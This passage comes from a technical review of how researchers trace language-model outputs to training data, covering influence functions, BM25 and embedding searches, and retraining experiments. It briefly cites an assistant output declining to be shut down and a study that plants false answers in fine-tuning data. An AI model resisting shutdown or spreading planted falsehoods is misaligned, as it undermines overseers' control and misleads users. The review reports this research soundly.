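| Name removed | Close to zero |
| Meaning changed | Lower |
| Unrelated sentence | Close to zero |
| Name placed before the description | Much lower |
| Name placed first and description removed | About the same as with the description |

The last two rows show that when the name came first, the remaining influence came from the name alone. According to the score, "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" would teach the model almost nothing about who held the office.

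A similar drop occurred with translations. The prompt was an English text about playing frisbee with a dog, and the output was its Mandarin translation. Most of the 100 highest-scoring training sequences also had English before Mandarin. According to the paper, reversing the order of the languages in such sequences reduced their influence on the 52-billion-parameter model by at least a factor of 10. The example with printed scores shows a smaller drop, from 0.116 to 0.030. However, the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so adding the English raised the score by 0.096 in the original order and by only 0.010 in the reverse order.

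The proposed explanation is that a model's lower layers begin processing the words it has already read, and its top layers work out the exact next word. Training on a sentence that begins with Pfaff's name changes how the lower layers represent the name, but it does not train the top layers to predict the name from the description. The researchers add that the score covers only small changes to the model's final parameters, so full training might connect the two orders in ways the score cannot detect.

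Paraphrases often change the order of information, so their influence scores may differ greatly. "The 9:15 ferry from Port Ellery goes to Skarn Island" and "Skarn Island is the destination of the 9:15 ferry from Port Ellery" state the same fact, but according to influence scores, only the first would help much when a model has to name the destination. BM25 would give the two sentences similar scores because it ignores word order.

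The experiment varied the context but never the answer, because "Zorald Pfaff" cannot be paraphrased. Another test gives some evidence about outputs that share almost no wording with the training text. The researchers translated two English outputs, one about the composition of water and one in which an assistant declines to be shut down, into Korean and Turkish. They measured how much the translations were influenced by the ten English training sequences that had most influenced each original. This influence was negligible in the smallest model, which had 810 million parameters, and grew with model size up to 52 billion parameters.

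### What influential passages share with the output

The same trend appears in the training passages that ranked highest for the small and large models.

| Output | Passage for the 810-million-parameter model | Passage for the 52-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant declines to be shut down | A report on Israeli politics containing "continue existing" | A science-fiction scene about leaving behind the computer Hal |
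| The solution to a problem about selling clips | A legal text about clips on an elevator | A calculation of the average number of friends in a group |
| A mock biography of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A post about the band Nickelback, which the biography mentions | A political satire about Brexit |
| A statement that the Consumer Price Index often measures inflation | A textbook passage naming the index | Economics notes naming the index |

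In the first three cases, the small model's passage shares little with the output except words, while the large model's passage shares a theme, method or tone. For the simple fact about inflation, both passages contain the answer.

These are selected examples. The researchers set aside passages whose influence came from only a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, and for some outputs they did not print the highest-ranked passage. Crowdworkers who read the top few passages for seven outputs found most of those passages relevant. However, many of the outputs came from an assistant based on a larger model than any of the four in the study, so their scores measure how training passages affect a studied model's prediction of text that another model wrote.

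EK-FAC treats layers separately, so the score can also be split by layer. For the inflation output, the top passages for the lower and upper layers contained the phrase "Consumer Price Index". The top passage for the middle layers discussed personal income, consumer confidence and the trade deficit without naming the index, so it is a same-topic text. A score computed only on the last layers, such as the influence function in the 2024 rewriting test, could miss such contributions.

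No single passage dominated an output. On the paper's scale, a score of 1 means adding one copy of a passage would multiply the output's probability by about 2.7. Among eight outputs examined in detail on the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the study, concludes that the models do not appear to recite individual training examples token by token.

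A small influence score does not show that the output is original. For the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, the highest-scoring passage was a book review that quotes the line in full, yet it scored only 0.009, probably because many other texts also quote the line.

### Documents that show a method

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method to compare factual questions with simple mathematics. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, slopes of lines or linear equations. Fine-tuned versions of the same models generated the answers, so the scored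 text is closer to the models' own output than in the earlier study.

The 500 top-ranked documents included one with the correct answer for 55% of the factual questions for the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% for the larger model. Some of these documents were in Spanish or Portuguese, so they stated the answer in entirely different words. The percentages are hard to read as success rates because the researchers chose questions so that each model got half of them wrong, and the larger model's questions were more obscure.

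For the reasoning questions, the researchers found an answer among the top 500 documents only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. They also counted cases where separate documents contained the individual steps. A partial search found some of these steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents from the sample that had not ranked in the top 500.

Documents that explain how to calculate a slope ranked high for the slope questions. At least one appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Some gave the formula, and others were code, such as a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line through two points.

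A training document can influence an answer without containing it, because the model writes out its working. Suppose the problem is to find the slope between the points (2, 3) and (5, 15). The model might write "15 − 3 = 12", then "5 − 2 = 3", and finally "12 / 3 = 4". The influence score covers all of this text. A document with the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) makes the model more likely to subtract the right numbers in the right order and then divide, whatever the numbers are, even though the document paraphrases neither the problem nor the answer. A document that only states that the slope between these two points is 4 helps with this problem and hardly any other.

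If this explanation is right, the same documents should help with many questions of one type, and in most cases they did. A document's score for one slope question was correlated with its score for another, while most pairs of factual questions showed no correlation. Ruis and colleagues also tried control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and these mostly showed no correlation either. However, some of the correlation seemed to come from how the steps were formatted.

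The main alternative explanation is that the models relied on rare documents that contained the answers but were missing from the sample. The researchers consider this unlikely for such basic arithmetic, especially since answers to many of the steps were in the sample and ranked low. They could not rule it out without scoring the entire training set.

### Why the scores do not predict retraining

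The derivation assumes that the loss has one lowest point and that training reaches it. Neither is generally true of neural networks. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues measured how this affects influence estimates for five types of network that recognise handwritten digits. They removed one training example at a time, retrained the network, and compared the change in test loss with the estimate. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match.

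Three differences explain most of the mismatch between influence function estimates and the results of retraining. Retraining from scratch can produce quite different parameters, while an influence function starts from the trained model's parameters. Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to that starting point. Since training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, some of the change after retraining reflects extra training rather than the missing example. In a small two-layer language model, these three differences also explained more of the mismatch than numerical errors did.

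Bae and colleagues then compared the scores with the effect of a more limited change to the finished network. They raised its loss on one example while keeping its parameters and its predictions on the training data as close as possible to the original. The scores' correlations with the results of this procedure, called the *proximal Bregman response function*, were between 0.81 and 0.99. They conclude that influence functions give "accurate answers to a different question", and that these answers are still useful for tasks such as finding mislabelled data.

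A high score means that a small push towards a reworded document would make the output more likely, but it does not show that the document was necessary. A model trained without it might learn the content elsewhere and still produce the same output. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC only against this kind of small change. Ruis and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter model, but only on fine-tuning data. Removing the most influential documents lowered its accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random, which supports the scores for groups of documents but does not test them for individual ones.

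### Scoring a concept instead of a sentence

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Concept Influence*, that a score for one output depends on all its words, including those unrelated to the behaviour of interest. In one of their examples, a fine-tuned model's advice on violent revenge also mentions identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions linked this advice to groups of training texts about legal terms, tax relief and food.

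Their method replaces the gradient of the output's log-probability with the gradient of a concept. The concept is a direction v in the model's *activations*, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, and v · a(x) measures how strongly it is present when the model processes a text x. The score becomes

gradient of (v · a(x)) · H⁻¹ g(z).

With a direction for "evil" behaviour, the advice on revenge led to training texts about criminality, conspiracy theories and slavery.

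To test the scores, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets in which half of the examples were harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice. They then removed the highest-scoring examples and fine-tuned again. Another language model rated how "evil" the results were. For Qwen2.5-7B, the concept score worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

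On a collection of real conversations with assistants, the best result came from a filter much simpler than the concept score. The filter measures v · a for each training example and uses no gradients. Training Qwen2-7B on all the conversations raised its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest gave a rating of 0.8, and the model followed instructions equally well. The filter took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the concept score.

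The concept score suits questions about general behaviour, but someone has to choose the concept first. It would be less useful for finding the source of a particular statement, because names and numbers are part of the statement's content even though they look like surface details.

### Newer models and stricter tests

Researchers can now compute influence scores for more recent open models, such as fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, 2026). *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) examined how EK-FAC scores change when a fine-tuning example keeps its prompt but gets a new answer. Examples that had been scored as harmful to the desired behaviour became helpful when their answers were replaced with ones that matched it. This shows that the score depends on more than the topic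 set by the prompt, but it does not test paraphrase, because the new answers differed in content as well as wording.

The strictest check so far requires retraining models, so it uses small ones. For *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that support a given fact or grammatical pattern. They kept the cases that only the model trained on all the data got right and checked whether influence functions could find the omitted sentences. To isolate the fact or pattern, they ranked training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct version of a test sentence than an incorrect version.

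The results for facts were weak. Sentences naming both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, made up at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences on one collection of texts and 26% on Wikipedia. Among the top Wikipedia sentences for K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, 66% named only one of the two. Some of these may not have contributed to the answer. Others may have contributed by making a name a more likely answer in general, even though they never state the fact.

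Results for grammar varied more. The best method reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars" but only 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", where BM25 scored 100% by matching words. Many of the other sentences that ranked high for reflexives were related in structure, such as "the boy hurt his knee". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), by Dai, Zhou and colleagues, tested whether such indirect examples matter by removing the most influential sentences that did not directly show the pattern being tested, for 15 grammatical patterns. Accuracy fell further than after removing the same number of sentences at random.

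## Searching the training data for texts of similar meaning

A search for similar meaning needs only the output and the training data, so it can cover far more text than influence scores, which require a gradient for every training document. A passage with the same meaning as the output is a plausible source for it. Such searches have found many reworded matches, and more recent studies have checked whether the documents closest in meaning to an output are also the ones that affected it most.

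### Reworded passages in GPT-2's output

In an early search for plagiarism, *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, Lee, Le and colleagues (2023) compared 120,000 texts by GPT-2 models of four sizes with OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's pretraining data. They counted exact copies as verbatim plagiarism. Paraphrase plagiarism was text reworded through synonyms, a new word order or translation into another language and back. Idea plagiarism was text that restated the main content of a passage at a different length.

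For each generated text, BM25 selected the ten most similar training documents. A plagiarism detector then compared them with the text sentence by sentence, using word counts weighted by rarity, and merged neighbouring matches into longer passages. The detector wrongly flagged many passages as paraphrases, so the researchers accepted a paraphrase only if a model trained to recognise paraphrases confirmed at least one pair of sentences and both sentences contained the same names, numbers and dates.

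The search found 1,193 different passages: 388 verbatim copies, 507 paraphrases and 298 cases of idea plagiarism. A test for exact copying would have missed two-thirds of them. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on three specialised collections. For each model, the table gives the percentage of 10,000 texts that contained each kind of match when the model picked every token from the 40 most probable.

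| Model | Data searched | Verbatim | Paraphrase | Idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 | Pretraining data | 0.65% | 0.32% | 0.38% |
| Fine-tuned on patent claims | Pretraining data | 0% | 1.71% | 1.61% |
| Fine-tuned on patent claims | Patent claims | 0% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on COVID-19 papers | COVID-19 papers | 0.46% | 5.48% | 4.85% |
| Fine-tuned on research abstracts | Research abstracts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

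The model fine-tuned on COVID-19 papers paraphrased them about twelve times as often as it copied them, while the model fine-tuned on abstracts produced no matches with the abstracts. This is probably because the COVID-19 papers resemble one another much more. To test this, the researchers removed 11,120 papers that were very similar to others and fine-tuned a new model. Its paraphrase rate was 4.06%, compared with 6.02% for a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen papers, while both models had a verbatim rate of 0.22%. This suggests that similar papers had jointly contributed to the paraphrases. However, if the search covered only the reduced collection, some of the difference could come from having fewer documents to match.

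Lee and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds. On one labelled test set, the detector found 79% of the paraphrases but only 30% of the idea cases. In a manual check, 12% of the paraphrases and 38% of the idea cases it reported were wrong. If these figures carry over to the main results, the detector missed more cases than it falsely reported. BM25 probably missed additional cases, since a paraphrase that shares few words with its source might never reach the detector.

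A match does not identify the source. In one printed example, the COVID-19 model generated the statement that heart disease, diabetes and hypertension increase the risk of severe illness. The matching paper made much the same statement and added obesity. Hundreds of other papers in the collection probably made that statement too, so the model could have learned it without this one.

### Judging novelty by meaning

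In *Un-Attributability*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) replaced the word-based first stage with embeddings and looked instead for outputs that have no close match in meaning anywhere in the pretraining data. They call these outputs novel and test for them in four steps.

1. They split the pretraining data into passages of up to 512 tokens and compute an embedding for each. The passages and the search index take up about 20 terabytes.
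2. They compute an embedding for the output and retrieve the 100 closest passages.
3. They cut the output and these passages into pieces of equal length, from 50 to 500 tokens, and compare them with a more precise model called ColBERTv2. It gives each token its own vector, which depends on the surrounding words. For every token in the output, it finds the closest token in the training passage, and then it adds up these similarities.
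4. They divide the best score by the number of tokens, and then by the score of human-written text that has gone through the same search.

Suppose a model's text scores 0.66 per token and comparable human text scores 0.60. The ratio is 1.10, so the model's text is 10% closer to the training data than the human text. A ratio below 1 would mean that the model's text is more novel than the human text by this measure.

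Earlier studies measured novelty by n-gram overlap, which makes paraphrased text look new. Replacing every tenth word of a 100-word passage with a synonym keeps 90% of the words but only 20 of the 93 eight-word runs. Replacing every fifth word leaves no eight-word run intact. Davydov and colleagues show a generated text alongside two training passages that contain the same information. Overlap in longer n-grams does not reveal the connection, but embedding similarity remains high.

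They applied the test to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models, in versions with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. For open-ended writing, they compared the models' output with 1,210 long human-written Reddit texts and scientific papers that the models had not been trained on. When the models wrote without a prompt, their text was closer to the training data than the human text was, at every length up to 500 tokens. The gap was widest for short pieces and generally narrowed with length. The researchers conclude that models draw on training data over much longer stretches than n-gram studies had suggested.

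The gap almost disappeared when the models read the first 1,000 tokens of a human document and continued it. SmolLM's continuations were about as novel as the human ones, and SmolLM2's were slightly less novel. This comparison is fairer because both continuations have the same subject. In the test without a prompt, the human excerpts were a random selection, so their subjects could differ from the models'. A model that writes about a common subject will have closer matches in the training data than a scientist who writes about an unusual one, even if both use their own words. Longer texts might also score as more novel because small models tend to become incoherent as they write more, and incoherent text has no close match in the training data.

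For this reason, the researchers counted only correct answers when testing the models on mathematics and factual questions. The models' solutions to mathematics problems were about as close to the training data as the reference solutions, which is unsurprising when a problem can be solved in only one way. On factual questions, most models' answers were further from the training data than the reference answers. Fine-tuning SmolLM2 to follow instructions made its output more novel on both tests and on a rewriting task, and the 360-million-parameter versions produced more novel output than the larger ones.

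A text's novelty score may have little to do with its content, as one example shows. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the larger SmolLM2 model answered that it is not harmful and scored 388% above the reference answer. The instruction-tuned version warned that gum can block the digestive system and scored 49% below the reference. That warning is ordinary health advice, even though its low score suggests novelty. The 388% figure is also suspicious. ColBERTv2 gives each token a similarity of at most 1, so the reference answer, a plain sentence about digestion, can have averaged at most about 0.2. Scores for such short answers may depend partly on their length.

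Using human text as the standard also limits the conclusions, because people often write things that others have already written in different words. A model whose text is as novel as human text may therefore still be restating its training data, and the test shows only that it does so no more than a person would.

### Do the closest documents have the most influence?

Davydov and colleagues point out that their test does not measure causal influence. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) measured how far similarity and influence agree. They had six models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, complete 100 openings such as "The capital city of France is". For each opening and its completion, they ranked the same 100,000 web documents twice, once by similarity, using BM25, and once by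 influence, using scores computed with EK-FAC.

Agreement between two rankings is the share of documents they have in common down to a given depth. For OLMo2-1B, BM25's top 100 contained on average only 11 of the 100 most influential documents, though two unrelated rankings would share 0.1. With a simpler influence score that leaves out the Hessian, the overlap was about 1%.

Influence scores also predict BM25's top documents better than BM25 scores predict the most influential ones. Of BM25's top 100 documents, 34% were among the 1,000 most influential, while 28% of the 100 most influential documents were in BM25's top 1,000. The difference was larger in another test, which mixed one method's top 100 with 100 random documents and measured the probability that a top document scored higher than a random one under the other method. This probability was 0.83 when influence scores were used to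 identify BM25's top documents and 0.63 when BM25 scores were used to identify the most influential ones, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Anders and colleagues suggest a compromise that takes little computation: BM25 picks the candidates, and influence scores reorder them. The 0.83 is weak support for this, because it shows that influence scores usually favour the documents BM25 picks, not how many of the influential documents BM25 finds. If BM25 picked 1,000 candidates, it would leave out 72 of the 100 most influential documents before the reordering began.

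These figures have several limits. The 100,000 documents are a tiny random sample of a web collection used to pretrain OLMo 2, so the sample almost certainly missed the most influential documents in the full data. It is unclear whether the other models were trained on these documents. The influence ranking also ignored the sign of the scores, so a document that made the output less likely could rank high. The study does not show how well embedding similarity would agree with influence.

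*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* gives a partial answer. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained one small GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on old books from Project Gutenberg. For a generated text, they trained the model for one more step on the passages that each method ranked highest, then measured how much the text's probability changed, up or down.

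DABGO trains one copy of the model to make the generated text more likely and another to make it less likely. It then ranks training passages by how much their loss differs between the two copies, with the largest difference first. This ranking assumes that if learning the output affects the model's prediction of a passage, learning the passage should affect its prediction of the output.

| Passages chosen by | Wikipedia, top passage | Old books, top passage | Old books, top 20 |
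|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 159% | 76% | 104% |
| Embedding similarity | 44% | 128% | 259% |
| DABGO | 134% | 98% | 471% |
| Random choice | 2% | 43% | 43% |

For factual sentences, the passage with the most shared words had the largest effect. For fiction, embedding similarity did better than BM25, and DABGO did best once the step included enough passages. In one example, the model continued a sentence from a Civil War novel with a confused first-person account of a battle. BM25's top passage was about people smoking in an unrelated romance, while the top passages from the embedding search and DABGO were battle scenes from the Civil War novel. Style seems to come from many passages at once, and few of their exact words need to reappear.

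To test the rankings more directly, Berdoz and colleagues retrained the fiction model without the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked passages for each of four generated texts. Removing the passages chosen by DABGO raised the loss on those texts the most. Four texts are too few to establish how large the advantage is, but the result agrees with the table.

### Paraphrased sources and decoys

In ordinary training data, a passage may be one of thousands with the same meaning. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) avoided this problem by using invented facts. Three language models wrote 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places, objects and ideas that do not exist. The researchers added paraphrases of the articles and new texts that put the same key facts in a different context. They also added decoys, which kept an article's topic, names and much of its wording but removed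 or changed the facts needed to answer questions about it.

They further pretrained nine open models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on this collection and then asked the models short questions about the articles. Search methods ranked the documents using the answer and, in some cases, the question. A search succeeded if the top ten included the original article or any valid reworded version, but decoys did not count.

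Li and colleagues compared eleven existing search methods with their own ranker. They trained the ranker on answers whose source articles they knew, using decoys as examples of wrong sources, and tested it on articles not used in training. The table shows success rates averaged over the nine models. The figures for existing methods are from the best one for each model and type of question.

| Type of question | Best existing search | Trained ranker |
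|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Wrapped in a role-play scenario | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Important words replaced | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |

Even with plain questions, the best existing search method missed every valid version of the source in more than 40% of cases. MinHash, which estimates how many short runs of text two documents share, had a success rate close to 0% throughout. This result is weak evidence about paraphrase, because a short answer shares almost no runs with a whole article even if it copies the crucial phrase. BM25, which had done well in other tests with invented facts, was not among the eleven methods tested.

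Much of the success came from the question, which the model did not write. For Llama 3.1 8B, one embedding search found a valid source in 28.9% of cases when given the plain question and the answer, but in only 3.7% when given the answer alone. A name in the question can lead the search to the right article. Someone who has a model's text but not the prompt may therefore find its sources much harder to trace than the main results suggest.

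The test also counts the article behind the question as the right source without checking whether the answer depended on it. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer but does not prove that the document caused it.

### Removing the top-ranked documents

*DATE-LM* also removed the documents that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. One of its tests used 285 facts, each stated in ten of the 6,708 fine-tuning examples. The table compares BM25 with LESS, which compares gradients and accounts for the Adam optimiser. The first two columns of figures give the share of the supporting examples that each method ranked in its top 50. The last two give the share of facts that the model still got right after fine-tuning without the method's top ten examples.

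| Model | Found by BM25 | Found by LESS | Right answers without BM25's choices | Right answers without LESS's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 78.0% | 17.4% | 49.3% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.8% | 16.5% | 35.7% | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.6% | 3.6% | 39.3% | 29.3% |

BM25 was far better than LESS at finding the examples that stated a fact, but removing the examples LESS chose made the model lose more facts. This was true for Llama 3.1 8B even though LESS found less than 4% of the supporting examples. A method's success at finding matching statements therefore does not show how well it finds the data the model needs.

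There are several possible reasons. If BM25 left two of the ten statements of a fact in the data, the models might still have learned the fact from those two. Many of the facts were also in the models' pretraining data, which the experiment did not change. And LESS may have picked examples that taught the models how to answer this type of question, in which case removing them would also have hurt answers about other facts. *DATE-LM* does not distinguish between these explanations, and its five repeated runs varied the answers of a retrained model rather than the training.

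### What a match can prove

A search by meaning can prove that the training data contained a statement, even in different words, and show a reader exactly where. The model could then have learned the statement from that document. Such a search requires the complete training data, which is why Davydov and colleagues studied SmolLM rather than a leading commercial model. If a thorough search finds nothing close, the output probably does not restate any single passage. It may still depend on many documents that each supplied a small part, or on documents that taught a method, such as the influential ones containing formulas for the slope of a line.

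Texts can be similar without one influencing the other, and this is easiest to see when they share only words. Anders and colleagues had OLMo2-1B complete the sentence "To open the locked door, you'll need". BM25, which matches words, ranked a document about Scrum, a way of organising software projects, third, but by influence it ranked 9,772nd out of 100,000. A search by meaning would probably not have ranked that document so high, but it might still rank the two word orders of the Astrobia sentence equally, although their influence scores differed greatly.

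*DATE-LM* reports an opposite case. The researchers corrupted half of the fine-tuning examples for each of a set of common answers, always in the same way. One corrupted example completes "Caciocavallo was created in the country of" with "Canada", although this cheese comes from Italy. After fine-tuning, a model also completed "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada". The two prompts share only the word "in", and one is about a cheese while the other is about the death of an Italian businessman.

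Llama 3.1 8B gave the planted wrong answers to 43.6% of the test questions after training on the altered collection, compared with 1.9% when the researchers left out the corrupted data. They then took test questions that a model had consistently answered with the planted error, removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each answer, and fine-tuned again. Llama 3.1 8B still gave the planted answer 27.3% of the time after the examples ranked highest by BM25 were removed, compared with 1.0% when the ranking came from a method that compares the directions of gradients.

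The experiment has no comparison with randomly removed examples, so it is unclear how much of either drop would have happened anyway. It also removed examples in groups, so it did not measure the effect of the cheese sentence alone. Still, the examples that led the model to place Ferrero's death in Canada did not have to mention him, and a search for statements about his death would have missed them.

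## Retraining with and without a document

The most direct way to find out what a document changed is to train one model with it and another without it. A single comparison is rarely enough, because the chance difference between two training runs is usually larger than the effect of one document among millions. Researchers therefore average over many models or remove many documents at once.

### Averaging over hundreds of models

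In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Jagielski and colleagues (2021) used the same 400 models to measure the effects of about two million documents. They trained each model on a different random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and about 300 had not. The *counterfactual influence* of a document x on a text y is

infl(x → y) = (average of M(y) over models trained with x) − (average of M(y) over models trained without x),

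where M(y) measures how well a model predicts y. In this study, it is the share of tokens in y that the model gets right if it always picks the most probable next token. If the models trained with x get 46% of the tokens right and the others get 41%, the influence is 0.05. When y is x itself, the researchers call the result *counterfactual memorisation*.

Averaging over many models makes the measurement much more precise. If the models' scores vary independently, the difference between an average over 100 models and an average over 300 has about a twelfth of the random error of a comparison between two single models. *TRAP* (2026), a study of privacy, also notes that one pair of models gives an estimate that is right on average but noisy. Zhang and colleagues checked how many models they needed by ranking documents with separate sets of models. The rankings agreed closely once each set contained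 about 96.

Training so many models was feasible only because each had about 112 million parameters. The models were trained for 60 passes over their data, and memorisation grew with the number of passes. Large models are usually trained on most of their pretraining documents far fewer times, so a single document would probably have less effect on a 112-million-parameter model in ordinary pretraining.

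The researchers repeated the procedure with news articles, web pages and Wikipedia. Individual training documents had almost no influence on a typical news article outside the training data. Some articles were exceptions, including some of the 24,576 written by Grover, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the same news collection. The table shows pairs the researchers picked from different parts of the range of influence.

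| Text to predict | Training document | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Real report on archaeologists in Israel | The same text | 0.378 |
| Real report on a book by Benedict XVI | Almost the same report on another website | 0.121 |
| Real report on an ice hockey match | A slightly reworded version | 0.067 |
| Real report on a recall of turkey meat | A more detailed report on the recall | 0.036 |
| Grover's list of exchange rates for 15 April | A real list for 15 March | 0.181 |
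| Grover's rules for a radio competition | Real rules for another competition | 0.054 |
| Grover's report on India's monsoon forecast | A real report on the 2018 forecast | 0.022 |

Among the real articles, influence fell as the wording diverged. Most of the links to Grover's articles came from templates, such as the exchange rates, where the new text keeps the old sentences and changes the numbers. The monsoon report is closer to a new article, with a different forecast and a different official, but it still shares whole phrases with its training document, including a definition of normal rainfall. The training document's influence on the report was 0.022, barely above 0.02, the level below which the researchers could no longer see any relationship between paired documents.

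The highest influence on Grover's articles was about half the highest influence on real ones. One possible reason is that the researchers missed stronger sources, since they examined only the first two million documents of the news collection and Grover had trained on all of it. They also measured how well the 400 small models predicted Grover's articles, so their figures do not show what Grover itself would have written if a document had been missing from its training data.

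None of these pairs is a real paraphrase. In the published version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues (2023) expect that larger models might show strong influence between documents that share meaning but no text. They suggest testing this with old and new versions of Wikipedia articles, which often state the same facts in different words.

### When several documents teach the same fact

Even a perfectly precise measurement can be misleading if the training data contains the same information more than once. Suppose five documents state in different words that the lighthouse on Skarn Island was built in 1871. Any one of them is enough to teach a model the date, and the others add nothing. When asked about the lighthouse, a model gives "1871" a probability of 80% if it has learned the date and 2% if it hasn't.

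| Documents left out | Probability of "1871" |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Any one | 80% |
| Any four | 80% |
| All five | 2% |

Each document has a leave-one-out effect of zero, yet together they account for 78 percentage points.

Training on random subsets partly solves this problem, because some subsets leave out the other four documents. If each subset contains a random quarter of the data, all four are missing from about 32% of subsets (0.75⁴). The fifth document makes a difference only in those cases, so its counterfactual influence on the probability of "1871" is about 25 percentage points (0.32 × 78). If each subset contains half of the data, the influence drops to about 5 points (0.5⁴ × 78). With 50 such documents and random quarters, it would be less than 0.0001 points. A document's counterfactual influence therefore depends on both the document and how much of the other data the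 researchers leave out.

As with the two ferry documents, the Shapley value would give each of the five documents the same share, 15.6 points. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves that the Shapley value and the leave-one-out effect differ in this way whenever each kind of content has at least two documents and any one of them would be enough.

A zero leave-one-out effect shows that removing one document while keeping all the others did not change the measured result. It does not show that the model learned nothing from that document, or that the developer could have removed every document of its kind without changing the result. Crediting each document with the full effect of the group is the opposite mistake, because the effects credited to the five documents would then add up to 390 percentage points, five times the total effect.

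Retraining without a document also leaves in place any other documents that were based on it. If a local historian discovered the date and four websites paraphrased the historian's article, removing the article from the dataset would not remove the websites. The measured effect would be zero, even though the websites could not have reported the date without the article.

### Records with nearly identical copies

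In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this sharing happens in practice. They built a dataset of 1,500 questions with answers, made up of 1,000 unique records and five variants of each of another 100. The five variants were the original record and four copies, each with one token of the answer replaced by a random token.

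They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of the collection. They then calculated each record's influence on itself and on every other record. They used loss instead of accuracy and reversed the subtraction, so a positive figure still means that training on a record improved the prediction.

The experiment tested how much of an answer a model could reproduce. A model trained on all 1,500 records answered the question, and *BLEU*, a score developed for machine translation, measured how closely its answer matched the original. BLEU separately calculates the shares of single tokens, pairs, triples and runs of four tokens in the new text that also occur in the reference text. It takes the fourth root of the product of these four shares and lowers the result if the new text is shorter than the reference. A score of 1 means a perfect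 match, and 0 means essentially no overlap.

| Average | Unique records | Records with five variants |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the record on itself | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| BLEU score of the model's answer | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Records with variants had about a third as much influence on themselves as unique records did, but the model's answers were much closer to the originals. Judging only by a record's influence on itself, a reader would conclude that the model had memorised the unique records more strongly. The last row shows that a unique record had about nine times as much influence on its own prediction as any other record did, while for a record with variants, the next most influential record was almost as important as the record itself. In the case that the researchers plot, the five largest influences came from the record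 and its four altered copies.

Unlike the lighthouse documents, the copies did not completely replace one another. If the models had learned everything from one copy, an original would have mattered only when a model's half of the data contained none of the other four, which happens about 6% of the time. Its influence on itself would have fallen from 1.41 to about 0.09. The measured value was 0.495, which suggests that the models kept learning from additional copies.

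An answer could get a high BLEU score and still have facts wrong. When asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from, the model reproduced most of the original answer, including a sentence about finding a name that would be attractive to the American market. Its answer scored 0.499, even though it credited the name to a John L. L. Smith in the 1960s instead of Lee Lantz in 1977.

All the variants had the same question and differed from the original by one token, so they were near-duplicates rather than paraphrases. The experiment shows that influence can spread across several similar documents and make each one look less important. It does not show how much this happens when documents share content but not wording.

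### Removing every document about a fact

If single documents can replace one another, removing the whole group is a better test of whether a model depends on them. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this on a large scale in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. Then they sampled trivia questions, such as which city Dante was born in, and deleted every document that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, about 30% of C4. A second model trained on the remaining documents did much worse than the first on questions that many documents had covered.

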